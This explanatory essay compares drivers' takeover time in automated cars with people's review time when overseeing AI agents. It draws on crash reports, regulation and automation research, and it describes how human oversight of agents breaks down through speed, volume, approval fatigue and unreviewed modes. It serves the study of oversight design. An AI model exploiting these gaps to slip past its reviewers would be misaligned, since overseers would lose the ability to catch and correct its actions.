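# Takeover time in driving and review time in AI oversight

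## What takeover time and review time measure

Takeover time is the time a driver needs to resume control of a car that has been managing its own steering and speed. Review time is the time a person spends checking what an AI system has written or is about to do. Drivers and reviewers have much the same job, which is to supervise a machine that is usually right and catch its mistakes before they do damage. A driver may get a few seconds for this, while a reviewer may get minutes or days, or have no deadline at all. Whether the extra time makes reviewing easier depends partly on what happens while the person is still thinking.

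At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph. Its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which steers and controls speed. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the same lane. The driver of a Chevrolet in front of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found no record that the Ford's driver or BlueCruise braked or steered before the impact (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

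The car failed to slow partly because of how it was designed. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not brake for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it feared false alarms because, at high speed, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing affects surrounding traffic. Ford would not have expected automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react under such conditions either, so avoiding the Honda was up to the driver.

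Suppose a developer is using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps with tools, such as running commands or sending messages, with little human input between steps. When the agent is about to run the project's tests, a box appears on the developer's screen with the command `npm test`, a short description, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" This is a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one agent action before it runs.

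Anthropic's documentation shows four possible answers. "Yes" runs the command. "No" blocks it and, if the developer adds no comment, ends the agent's turn. The other two also approve the command, but they affect later actions too. One saves a rule so that the developer isn't asked about that command again. The other switches the session to "auto mode", in which a classifier (an automatic check) reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place.

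The tests don't run while the developer is away, but the Ford kept moving at about 33 meters per second whatever its driver was doing.

### Requested and unrequested takeovers

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that the US road-safety regulator has adopted. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by which parts of the driving the person handles and which the system handles. Most of the argument about takeovers concerns Levels 2 and 3.

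At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The driver must step in, without being asked, to deal with whatever the system fails to recognize. SAE International's 2026 revision of the standard describes this as "continual driver supervision necessary". At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all of the driving in set conditions, such as slow traffic on a freeway. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise it, but has to be ready to drive when the system reaches its limits and issues an alert, called a takeover request. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene", and the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets rules for cars that keep their lane without driver input, uses "transition demand" to mean roughly the same thing.

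SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being receptive, using the example of a fire alarm, which people can hear go off without having been watching it. A Level 3 user has to be able to notice an alert but, unlike a Level 2 driver, does not have to watch for problems.

In a requested takeover, the system detects the problem and the person responds. In an unrequested takeover, the driver must notice the failure because the system gives no alert. A comment on *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, calls a handoff "positive" when the computer gives control away and "negative" when the human takes it. A request gives the driver time as well as information. According to SAE International's standard, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request, and should issue it early enough for the person to respond properly. The standard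 does not specify how many seconds that is.

Requested and unrequested takeovers do not correspond exactly to the levels of automation. A Level 3 user also has to react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tire that drags the car to the left, even if no alert sounds. And some alerts give the driver no extra time. In an example from SAE International, a steering-assistance feature loses one of its cameras and switches itself off just as a warning message appears, so the driver has to steer immediately.

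If nobody responds, a Level 2 car generally carries on as before. Some Level 2 cars will brake to a stop when the driver gives no sign of still supervising, but the car may reach a hazard first. A Level 3 car covered by the United Nations lane-keeping regulation must perform a "minimum risk maneuver" if the driver does not take over during the transition demand. This is an automatic procedure for reducing the danger, which can mean coming to a stop. SAE International's standard does not require this of Level 3 cars, because it only classifies systems, but it describes cars that stop in their lane if the user ignores a request to take over for too long.

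### The stages of an intervention

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. Others measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel, which happens sooner, so "takeover time" may mean different things in different papers. When there is no request, timing has to start at the critical event, such as a stopped car appearing in the driver's lane.

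Takeover time is the time a driver uses to take over. It differs from the time budget, which is the time available from the request, or from the moment the hazard becomes visible, to the collision or the system's limit. Liang and colleagues point out that the time budget must be at least as long as the takeover time.

AI oversight needs the same two concepts, which are easy to confuse. The review window is the time in which a person can examine an AI system's output or proposed action and still change the outcome. Review time is how much of that window the person spends looking. For example, someone may have a week to check a document but spend only ten seconds on it.

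Neither takeover time nor review time covers a whole intervention, which has five stages:

1. Noticing that something may be wrong.
2. Understanding what it is.
3. Deciding what to do.
4. Acting, by pressing the brake or clicking "No".
5. The action taking effect.

The intervention succeeds if all of this fits into the time to irreversible harm, which runs from when an error could first be noticed to when its damage can no longer be undone:

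*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect < time to irreversible harm*

Timing starts when the error becomes noticeable, so any time the person then spends looking elsewhere counts as part of the first stage.

The last stage is easy to forget, since the human has finished by then. At highway speed it can be the longest. Suppose a driver in a car like the Ford, doing 74.7 mph (33.4 meters per second), can first make out a stopped vehicle from 200 meters away. The collision is 6 seconds off. Suppose also that the driver brakes at 5 meters per second squared, the figure the United Nations uses to decide when a collision risk counts as imminent. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which comes to about 112 meters. That leaves 88 meters, or a little over 2.6 seconds, for noticing, understanding, deciding and getting a foot onto the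 brake. More than half of the six seconds has gone to the car. (A swerve usually needs less road than a stop, provided the next lane is empty.)

A driver who takes 3 seconds instead will still hit the stopped vehicle, but at about 24 mph. So the condition is the threshold for preventing all of the harm, and a person who narrowly misses it may still prevent most of it. Similarly, halting a software agent's deletion halfway through saves the files the agent had not yet reached.

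An AI agent can keep acting after a person intervenes, much as a car keeps moving after the driver brakes. For example, a developer can change Claude Code's permission rules while the agent is working, perhaps to forbid a certain command. According to Anthropic, the new rule applies from the agent's next use of a tool. In versions before 2.1.234, it didn't apply until the agent had finished its turn, so the agent might have taken many more steps first, even if the developer reacted just as quickly.

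The formula simplifies real interventions, in which the stages overlap and a startled driver may brake before understanding the situation. It also covers only time. A person with plenty of time can still approve the wrong command, and attention may slip during long monitoring (the vigilance decrement), when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect) or after many routine prompts (approval fatigue).

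### Three arrangements for reviewing an AI system

How much time a reviewer has depends heavily on when the review happens relative to the action. Reviewers commonly decide whether to approve an action beforehand, monitor it live with a stop button, or inspect it afterwards.

The developer with the permission prompt is working under approval before an action. Review time starts when the prompt appears, but the countdown to harm has not started, because the command will not run unless the developer approves it. Likewise, errors in a draft written by an AI system do no harm before someone sends or publishes it, however late the reader gets to it. On time alone, approval therefore meets the success condition almost automatically.

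But the agent stands idle while it waits, and the delay can cause harm. If the agent is repairing a website that has gone down, each minute of waiting prolongs the outage. The reviewer's answer also has to be right the first time. Claude Code lets a developer attach a comment to a "Yes", but the agent receives it only after the command has run, so a developer with a reservation needs to choose "No". The agent receives a comment attached to a "No" as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

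Under live monitoring, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and has some means of stopping it. The clock starts when an error first becomes visible in a log or on the screen, whether or not the person is looking. If the person does nothing, the agent continues. This is very close to Level 2 driving, since nobody alerts the supervisor and all five stages count against the time remaining. The risk depends on how fast the agent works and what it can access.

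With inspection afterwards, the person examines finished work, such as a log of what the agent did or changes already in use. The harm clock started when the mistake first became visible, which may have been hours before anyone opened the log. If the person does nothing, the results stand and their consequences continue. The review window may still be long. For example, a programmer can often restore last week's version of a file. But the window closes almost as soon as an email goes to the wrong customer. Driving has no real equivalent, because a driver can't undo a crash after it happens.

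Driving can also involve a person's approval. SAE International describes a driverless Level 4 car, which needs no human fallback, stopping because it detects an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. The assistant can take as long as the drivers behind will wait. The car can wait safely because, unlike the Ford in San Antonio, it has already stopped.

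Software doesn't always wait for approval, either. Even when Claude Code is set to ask for approval, it runs many read-only file commands without asking. It also has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a similar division for people building their own agents, in which rules determine what the agent may do automatically and the remaining requests go to a function the developer supplies. During one piece of work, a developer may therefore approve one command, watch the next few run without approval, and discover another the following morning.

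The arrangement can also change after the agent has finished. In a pipeline, each automated step triggers the next without waiting for a person. Suppose an agent writes a change to a program. If the change waits for a colleague's approval, the colleague can take all week. But if a pipeline tests the change, merges it and releases it, a colleague who reads it an hour later is reviewing software that customers are already using.

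## Four views on whether AI reviewers have more time than drivers

A reviewer who has a week to read a change to a program has more time than a driver, but one who reads it an hour after its release may be too late to prevent any harm. Writers on AI oversight disagree about which situation is more typical and whether a week would help much.

Writers hold four main views on whether AI reviewers have more time than drivers. Some think review can be slow, because most AI output has no effect until a person uses it. Some think agents act too fast, and produce too much, for people to keep up. Some think reviewers run out of attention before they run out of time. Others think the system's designers decide how much time reviewers have. Several writers hold more than one view.

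### Review can be slow

If a tenant asks a chatbot to summarize a rental contract, a wrong summary has no effect until the tenant acts on it. The tenant can reread it, compare it with the contract, ask a lawyer or ignore it, while a driver with a stopped car ahead has none of these options.

AI companies' advice to their users depends on this difference, because someone with three seconds couldn't follow it. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* encourages people to "verify important information from reliable sources". OpenAI also advises businesses to "keep a human in the loop for important work". In the Free Press Journal article *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*, the OpenAI executive Nick Turley said the company would keep telling users to "double-check the answers" until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains".

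The EU's AI Act rests on a similar assumption. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" systems, such as some used in courts or education. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can monitor them, interpret their output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. Overseers must also be able to stop the system with a button or something similar. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

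Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have for any of this. But a person can override an output only before it takes effect, and can reverse it only if the effects are reversible, so the rule works only when there is a review window.

UK guidance is more explicit about timing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers automated decision-making (ADM) with legal or similarly significant effects in its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human must be involved before an organization applies the decision to someone, and "at a time you can still change" what the system recommended. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The employee receives no warning until the manager has decided, so it doesn't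 matter how quickly the software flagged the problem.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls the period before an output takes effect the "critical window". In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS recommends that organizations give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time for review" and notes that the right amount depends on the question. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a driving offense.

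The EDPS doesn't assume that organizations will provide this time. It describes an algorithm that Polish job centers used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A decision about someone's unemployment support can surely wait an hour, but the advisers often didn't have an hour to spend on it.

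The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes decisions. These measures are a reasonable response to what happened in Poland, but they cost money, and an organization that bought the system to save staff time may not want to spend that time on review.

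Some agents also stop often enough for people to review their work slowly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and about 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. These figures suggest that people have had regular chances to intervene, but they don't show how long anyone spent reviewing. An agent can also do a lot of damage within ten steps, for example by deleting a database.

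Unlike drivers, programmers can also undo many mistakes. But the blog post *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* (2026) warns that a change can be "technically reversible" and still take a lot of work to reverse. If other programmers have spent a month building on a bad decision, undoing it may take more work than starting again.

### Agents outrun their reviewers

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents that work at "superhuman speed and scale" are hard to oversee, especially when several interact. They object that Article 14 of the AI Act, which lawmakers drafted before agents were in wide use, "(naively)" assumes that overseers can understand an agent's behavior in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

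They have doubts about two common safeguards. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if somebody has anticipated those events, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has, say, sent a customer's medical records to a stranger.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must design it for oversight and specify suitable measures. The organization using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to carry out complex oversight measures. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

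Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute raise a similar concern about groups of agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They warn of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene", meaning that agents do more than their overseers can keep up with. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

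In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, calls the idea of supervising AI one decision at a time "a comforting fiction". Kazim gives the example of a fraud-detection model that evaluates millions of transactions an hour. If each check took a person ten seconds, reviewing even one million transactions an hour would take about 2,800 people. Kazim thinks that when failures happen at machine speed, human review "at best" explains them "after the damage is done".

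Kazim's company sells tools for this problem, and fraud detection is an extreme case. An agent that drafts contracts produces far fewer items, and each can wait for review. But the arithmetic is right for systems that make decisions as fast as fraud detection does, and hiring a few more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem.

Speed and volume are separate problems, though writers often mention them together. Speed matters when an agent doesn't wait for approval, because a single action can do irreversible harm before anybody looks. Volume matters even when drafts can wait all day without doing any harm, because a reviewer who has to clear four hundred of them by evening can't spend long on each.

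Review can be slow even when an agent is fast, because an agent that stops for a permission prompt can't get ahead of its reviewer. But companies have a strong reason not to give reviewers that time. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the autonomy that is the reason for using an agent. A company that pays for an agent to work overnight won't want it to spend the night waiting for someone to click "Yes".

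### Attention runs out before time does

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where automatic systems had taken over most of the control. Designers wanted to remove unreliable human operators, but left them the tasks that designers didn't know how to automate. The operators also had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. The main irony is that the more advanced the automation is, the more may depend on the operator.

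Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than "about half an hour" on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms had to do the basic monitoring for rare faults, which leaves open who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

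Bainbridge also explained why a person who is paying attention may still need a long time to intervene well. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. A developer who returns to an agent after two hours is in a similar position. The permission prompt may show a short command, but judging it can require knowing what the agent did in that time.

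Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a computer makes decisions faster than its operator and uses more information. The operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable".

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the fact that people who use agents have to supervise them while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can properly read them, and the user keeps approving its repeated requests.

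After enough routine approvals, the user starts answering out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues describe this using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage fast thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. A user who has stopped following the agent closely also knows less about what it is doing, which makes the next decision harder to judge. If developers then train the agent on these approvals, they will be treating a tired user's approval as evidence of good work.

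Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorize actions within a long plan. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents are changing so quickly. They partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but note that reading an explanation also takes attention, and that a fluent one can make people trust a wrong answer.

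Their position paper draws on studies of older kinds of automation, early studies of AI users, and users' own accounts. It gives good reasons to expect reviewers' attention to decline, but its evidence can't show how quickly this happens or how much it matters for a particular job. The paper calls for more research on this.

One experiment with a coding agent suggests that attention isn't the whole problem either. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing the agent were confident even as they missed "silent defects", faults that produce no obvious error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the faults. More time spent on the same checks might not have helped.

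In April 2026 the writer Dan Davies asked how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check in a day without losing concentration. Someone who reads 240 words a minute could get through about 115,000 words in eight hours. Few people could check that many carefully, so the real limit must be lower, perhaps much lower. Davies suggested looking for the answer among newspaper editors and bank compliance staff, who check other people's writing for a living. But Davies expected companies to convince themselves that their own managers could exceed any recommended limit. A company that did this might not notice its mistake for a long time, because a manager who has lost concentration can still click "approve".

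Davies's question separates attention from time. Removing a deadline doesn't increase the number of pages a person can read well before lunch.

### Time is a design choice

Bainbridge thought designers should decide in advance which failures people could handle. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, the operator can shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Bainbridge added that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must decide at a rate people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

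In many proposals for AI agents, automatic checks handle individual actions, while people set limits and review plans, results or unusual cases. Kazim wants companies to define when an AI system may act alone, when it must ask a person and when it must halt, with a separate AI system monitoring it. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), routine work continues without review while it stays within a "declared envelope" of permitted behavior. Certain predefined actions trigger review, as do uncertainty in the agent and unusual system-wide behavior, such as rapidly growing costs.

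*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the purpose of such measures is to "keep consequential activity within assessable limits". A reviewer needs evidence, time, authority and a way to change the outcome, and without these approval becomes largely a formality. Restricting what an agent can do without further authorization leaves the reviewer with fewer decisions and more time for the important ones.

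Claude Code now runs in auto mode by default, but *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who still personally approve work on live infrastructure and messages to other people.

The strongest argument for limiting review is that asking people about everything can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two automatic guards that decide which of an agent's actions to send to a human reviewer. One sends five a day and the other sends five hundred. The second provides "more oversight and the worse outcome" because the reviewer gets tired.

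As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a day. Guard A sends five to the reviewer, who is fresh and stops all five. Guard B sends all ten, mixed in with 490 harmless ones. If the reviewer is clicking through the queue and stops only three, Guard B prevents less harm than Guard A, even though it flagged every dangerous action. Guard B does better only if the reviewer stops more than five. The paper's own results come from modeling, so they don't establish how quickly real reviewers tire.

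Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human time a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Mitchell and colleagues support many of the same measures, including limits on what agents may do alone, automatic checks before human review, and reviewing related actions in batches. But they don't think better software is enough. They consider the reviewer's working day part of oversight design, so they also recommend enforced breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and removing productivity targets that reward people for approving quickly.

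### Where the views fit together and where they part

Suppose a shop uses an agent to draft replies to customers. Each draft waits for an employee to review it, so the employee can take time over it. But the agent writes 400 drafts a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift, and by mid-afternoon the employee is barely reading them. The shop then lets the agent send delivery updates without review and holds back only refunds over $200. There are about 20 of these a day, so the employee now has about 24 minutes for each.

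All four views are right about this shop, each describing a different part of the same job. Most people who hold them would probably accept the new arrangement as an improvement. Its drawback is that nobody reads the delivery updates before customers do, so if the agent starts inventing delivery dates, the shop may first learn of it from a complaint.

The disagreements are sharper when the decisions are more serious. For example, a bank might let software decide loan applications while employees set the rules and inspect a sample. Under the ICO's draft guidance, neither designing a system nor making occasional spot checks counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision. The bank could still automate the decisions, but it would have to follow the stricter rules for those made without such involvement. The EDPS adds that employees inspect the sample after the decisions have taken effect,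 when some applicants may already have been harmed.

Kazim and the legal scholars agree that agents are too fast for people but differ about the remedy. Kazim's model of AI overseeing AI requires actions to be "reversible". Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that some of the most consequential actions agents take can be reversed. If they are right, designers can give people more time only by making the agent wait or forbidding the action.

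In its checklist, the EDPS takes the stricter position that an organization should not deploy a system that depends on constant human correction until it has fixed the underlying problems. That would rule out relying on reviewers to make up for a bad system, however much time they had.

Five factual questions separate the views:

1. Did drivers who crashed lack time? If many of them could have seen the hazard early enough and weren't looking, a longer review window may not help AI reviewers much either.
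2. Do reviewers catch more errors when they have longer? The advice to give people "sufficient time" assumes that they do. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that it depends on how they spend the time.
3. How quickly do an agent's actions become irreversible? This matters most when the agent doesn't wait for approval.
4. What does volume do to the time for each item? A reviewer with no deadline for any single document may still have only seconds for each one.
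5. Can design give people time? Automatic checks free up a reviewer's day, but they also decide which mistakes the reviewer never sees.

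## How long drivers need to take back control

Researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking back control, nearly always in simulators. On average, drivers steer or brake about three seconds after an alert. But it can take around 15 seconds before they watch the road as closely as they normally would, and in one experiment it took more than half a minute before they steered steadily.

The three-second figure comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

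Takeover times vary so widely partly because experimenters set drivers very different tasks. In one experiment, drivers had to brake as soon as they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took nearly 20 seconds. The second group may have been able to react just as quickly, but they had no reason to hurry.

### What makes a takeover faster or slower

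Zhang and colleagues analyzed the data in three ways, because each has a weakness.

One analysis compared conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers holding a phone and drivers with their hands free. Little else differs between such groups, so the phone probably explains any difference in their takeover times. But each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies.

Another analysis looked for correlations across all 520 averages. This uses far more data but makes it harder to tell causes apart. For example, studies with older participants reported slower takeovers, yet experiments that compared older and younger drivers directly found no consistent difference. The discrepancy probably arose because older people had taken part in different kinds of experiments.

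The last analysis used a statistical model to estimate each factor's effect while holding the others constant. The model also accounted for the tendency of results from the same study to be similar.

The table shows how many seconds various factors added to or subtracted from the average takeover time. The model's figures are changes from the 2.15 seconds it predicts for a typical experiment, in which a Level 3 car sounds an alert in an urgent situation while the driver is looking at something they aren't holding.

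| Factor | Comparisons within experiments | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low rather than high urgency | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 | not included |
| Any alert rather than none | −0.58 | not included |
| An alert with sound rather than only a visual one | −1.41 | −0.51 |

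The figures for traffic and for sound within experiments come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

Holding a device increases takeover time more than looking at one does, probably because the driver has to put it down. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers spent more time moving their arms from a task to the controls than noticing and understanding the alert. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently. A screen mounted near the windshield could be safer.

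A driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a visual alert. Vibrating alerts worked about as well as sounds in the few experiments that compared each with a visual message. Once an alert is easy to notice, refining it further seems to make little difference. Alerts that also indicated where the hazard was didn't speed up takeovers, although they might help drivers choose the right response.

Drivers of Level 2 cars took 2.14 seconds on average to take back control, compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Drivers at the higher levels usually had more time to respond and were more often doing something else, as those systems allow, so the difference doesn't mean that Level 2 is safer.

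In the earlier example of a stopped car 200 meters ahead, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. Someone who took the Level 2 average of 2.14 seconds would have less than half a second to spare.

### Why the average can mislead

A car with a shorter average takeover time can still have more crashes. Suppose 100 drivers test a car that gives them six seconds to take over. Ninety-nine of them take 2 seconds and one takes 20, so the average is 2.18 seconds, but the slowest driver crashes. If all 100 drivers take 3 seconds in a second car with the same limit, the average is longer but nobody crashes.

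Real takeover times look more like those in the first car. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. In 14 of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the experimenters reported both the mean and the median, which is the time of the driver in the middle. The mean was about 12% longer than the median because the slowest drivers raised it.

The average takeover time does give some information about the slow drivers. Across 397 of the group averages, the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The standard deviation was 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign experiment and 9.3 seconds in the one with the 60-second countdown. So when a change in conditions makes the average driver slower, it usually also makes takeover times vary more, and the slowest drivers may slow down by far more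 than the average.

But a crash may be caused by someone slower than anyone in an experiment, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to say how much time would be safe.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it asked them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The researchers concluded that designers should plan for this whole range instead of the average.

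The same problem arises with glances away from the road. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens of how long drivers looked at a display inside the car. Horrey and Wickens argued that analyzing average glances could lead to different conclusions about safety than analyzing the longest ones. The average glance at a display might be reassuringly short even if drivers occasionally stare at it for several seconds.

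ITS International's *Two seconds* reports simulator research in which about 20% of glances away from the road lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, and these led to about 80% of the simulated crashes. A long glance was therefore about 16 times as likely to lead to a crash as a short one, partly because a longer glance gives a hazard more time to appear. At 74.7 mph, a car travels about 53 meters in 1.6 seconds. A long glance also delays the driver's response if a car stops ahead just after the driver looks down.

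Automation makes long glances away from the road much more common. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, recorded where people looked on a public road in Gothenburg, Sweden. When they drove manually, 2% of their off-road glances lasted longer than two seconds, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. When they believed the car was driving itself and they didn't have to supervise it, 38% lasted longer than two seconds, and the longest lasted about five minutes, almost the whole automated drive.

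Those people were allowed to look away, unlike Level 2 drivers. But Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier study of assisted driving in which drivers were responsible for supervising the car. Some of them looked away for as long as 40 seconds when they were not reminded to pay attention.

### What drivers do with extra time

When drivers have more time to take over, they use more of it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review of 25 studies, also by Eriksson and Stanton, which compared the most common time budgets:

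| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Heikki Summala drew, in a review of braking in ordinary cars, between drivers' ability to act quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver with two seconds brakes as fast as possible, while one with ten may check the mirrors, adjust the seat and look at the traffic before touching the controls. A slow takeover can therefore be a sign of care.

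Part of the pattern may come from how experimenters measure takeovers. If a simulated car hits an obstacle after three seconds, they can't record a takeover time longer than that. They also leave drivers who never respond out of the average, so a short time budget excludes the slowest drivers and lowers the average. This probably exaggerates the effect but can't explain all of it, because drivers with long budgets often respond well before the deadline.

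Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, a dissertation from the National Technical University of Athens, finds a much weaker relationship. It includes a meta-analysis of 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3, which produced an equation for the average takeover time in seconds. Three of its terms are:

*0.111 × time budget − 4.081 (if the driver gets an alert) + 2.318 (if the takeover is urgent)*

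According to this equation, ten more seconds of budget would add only 1.1 seconds to the average takeover time. In Eriksson and Stanton's figures, increasing the budget from three seconds to seven added 1.9 seconds. By either estimate, drivers still have most of the extra time left when they first touch the controls.

The Athens estimate for alerts, a saving of more than four seconds, is about seven times the 0.58 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found within experiments. In an unadjusted comparison of their 520 averages, drivers took longer with an alert (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), probably because studies with alerts tended to involve Level 3 cars and longer time budgets. The within-experiment figure is the most trustworthy of the three because it comes from comparing drivers whose conditions were otherwise alike. An alert almost certainly helps, but how much must depend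 on whether the driver would have noticed the hazard anyway.

The two meta-analyses also differ on urgency. Zhang and colleagues found that urgent situations made takeovers faster, while in the Athens equation urgency adds 2.3 seconds to takeover time. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues defined urgency largely by how much time was available, while the Athens equation includes urgency and the time budget as separate factors. Experiments that changed only the time budget support Zhang and colleagues' finding, so it is the safer conclusion.

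#### Faster takeovers are often worse

Takeover time doesn't measure how safely a driver takes over. A driver who grabs the wheel in one second and swerves into the next lane still records a short time. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who had little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. The Athens meta-analysis similarly found that, across studies, shorter takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes.

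An emergency forces drivers to act quickly and also makes a crash more likely, so speed isn't necessarily what makes these takeovers dangerous. In some conditions, fast takeovers are safe. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 studies and found that simple experiments in basic simulators, with no other task to distract the driver, had both shorter takeovers and fewer crashes.

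An experiment by Sekadakis is more informative because it varied how the car communicated with the driver. One version of a simulated car had a standard interface, while another gave clearer information through images, sound and touch. With the second version, drivers noticed the request to take over sooner, but took longer to take over once they had noticed it, and they came dangerously close to a collision less often. They seem to have used the time they saved to respond more carefully.

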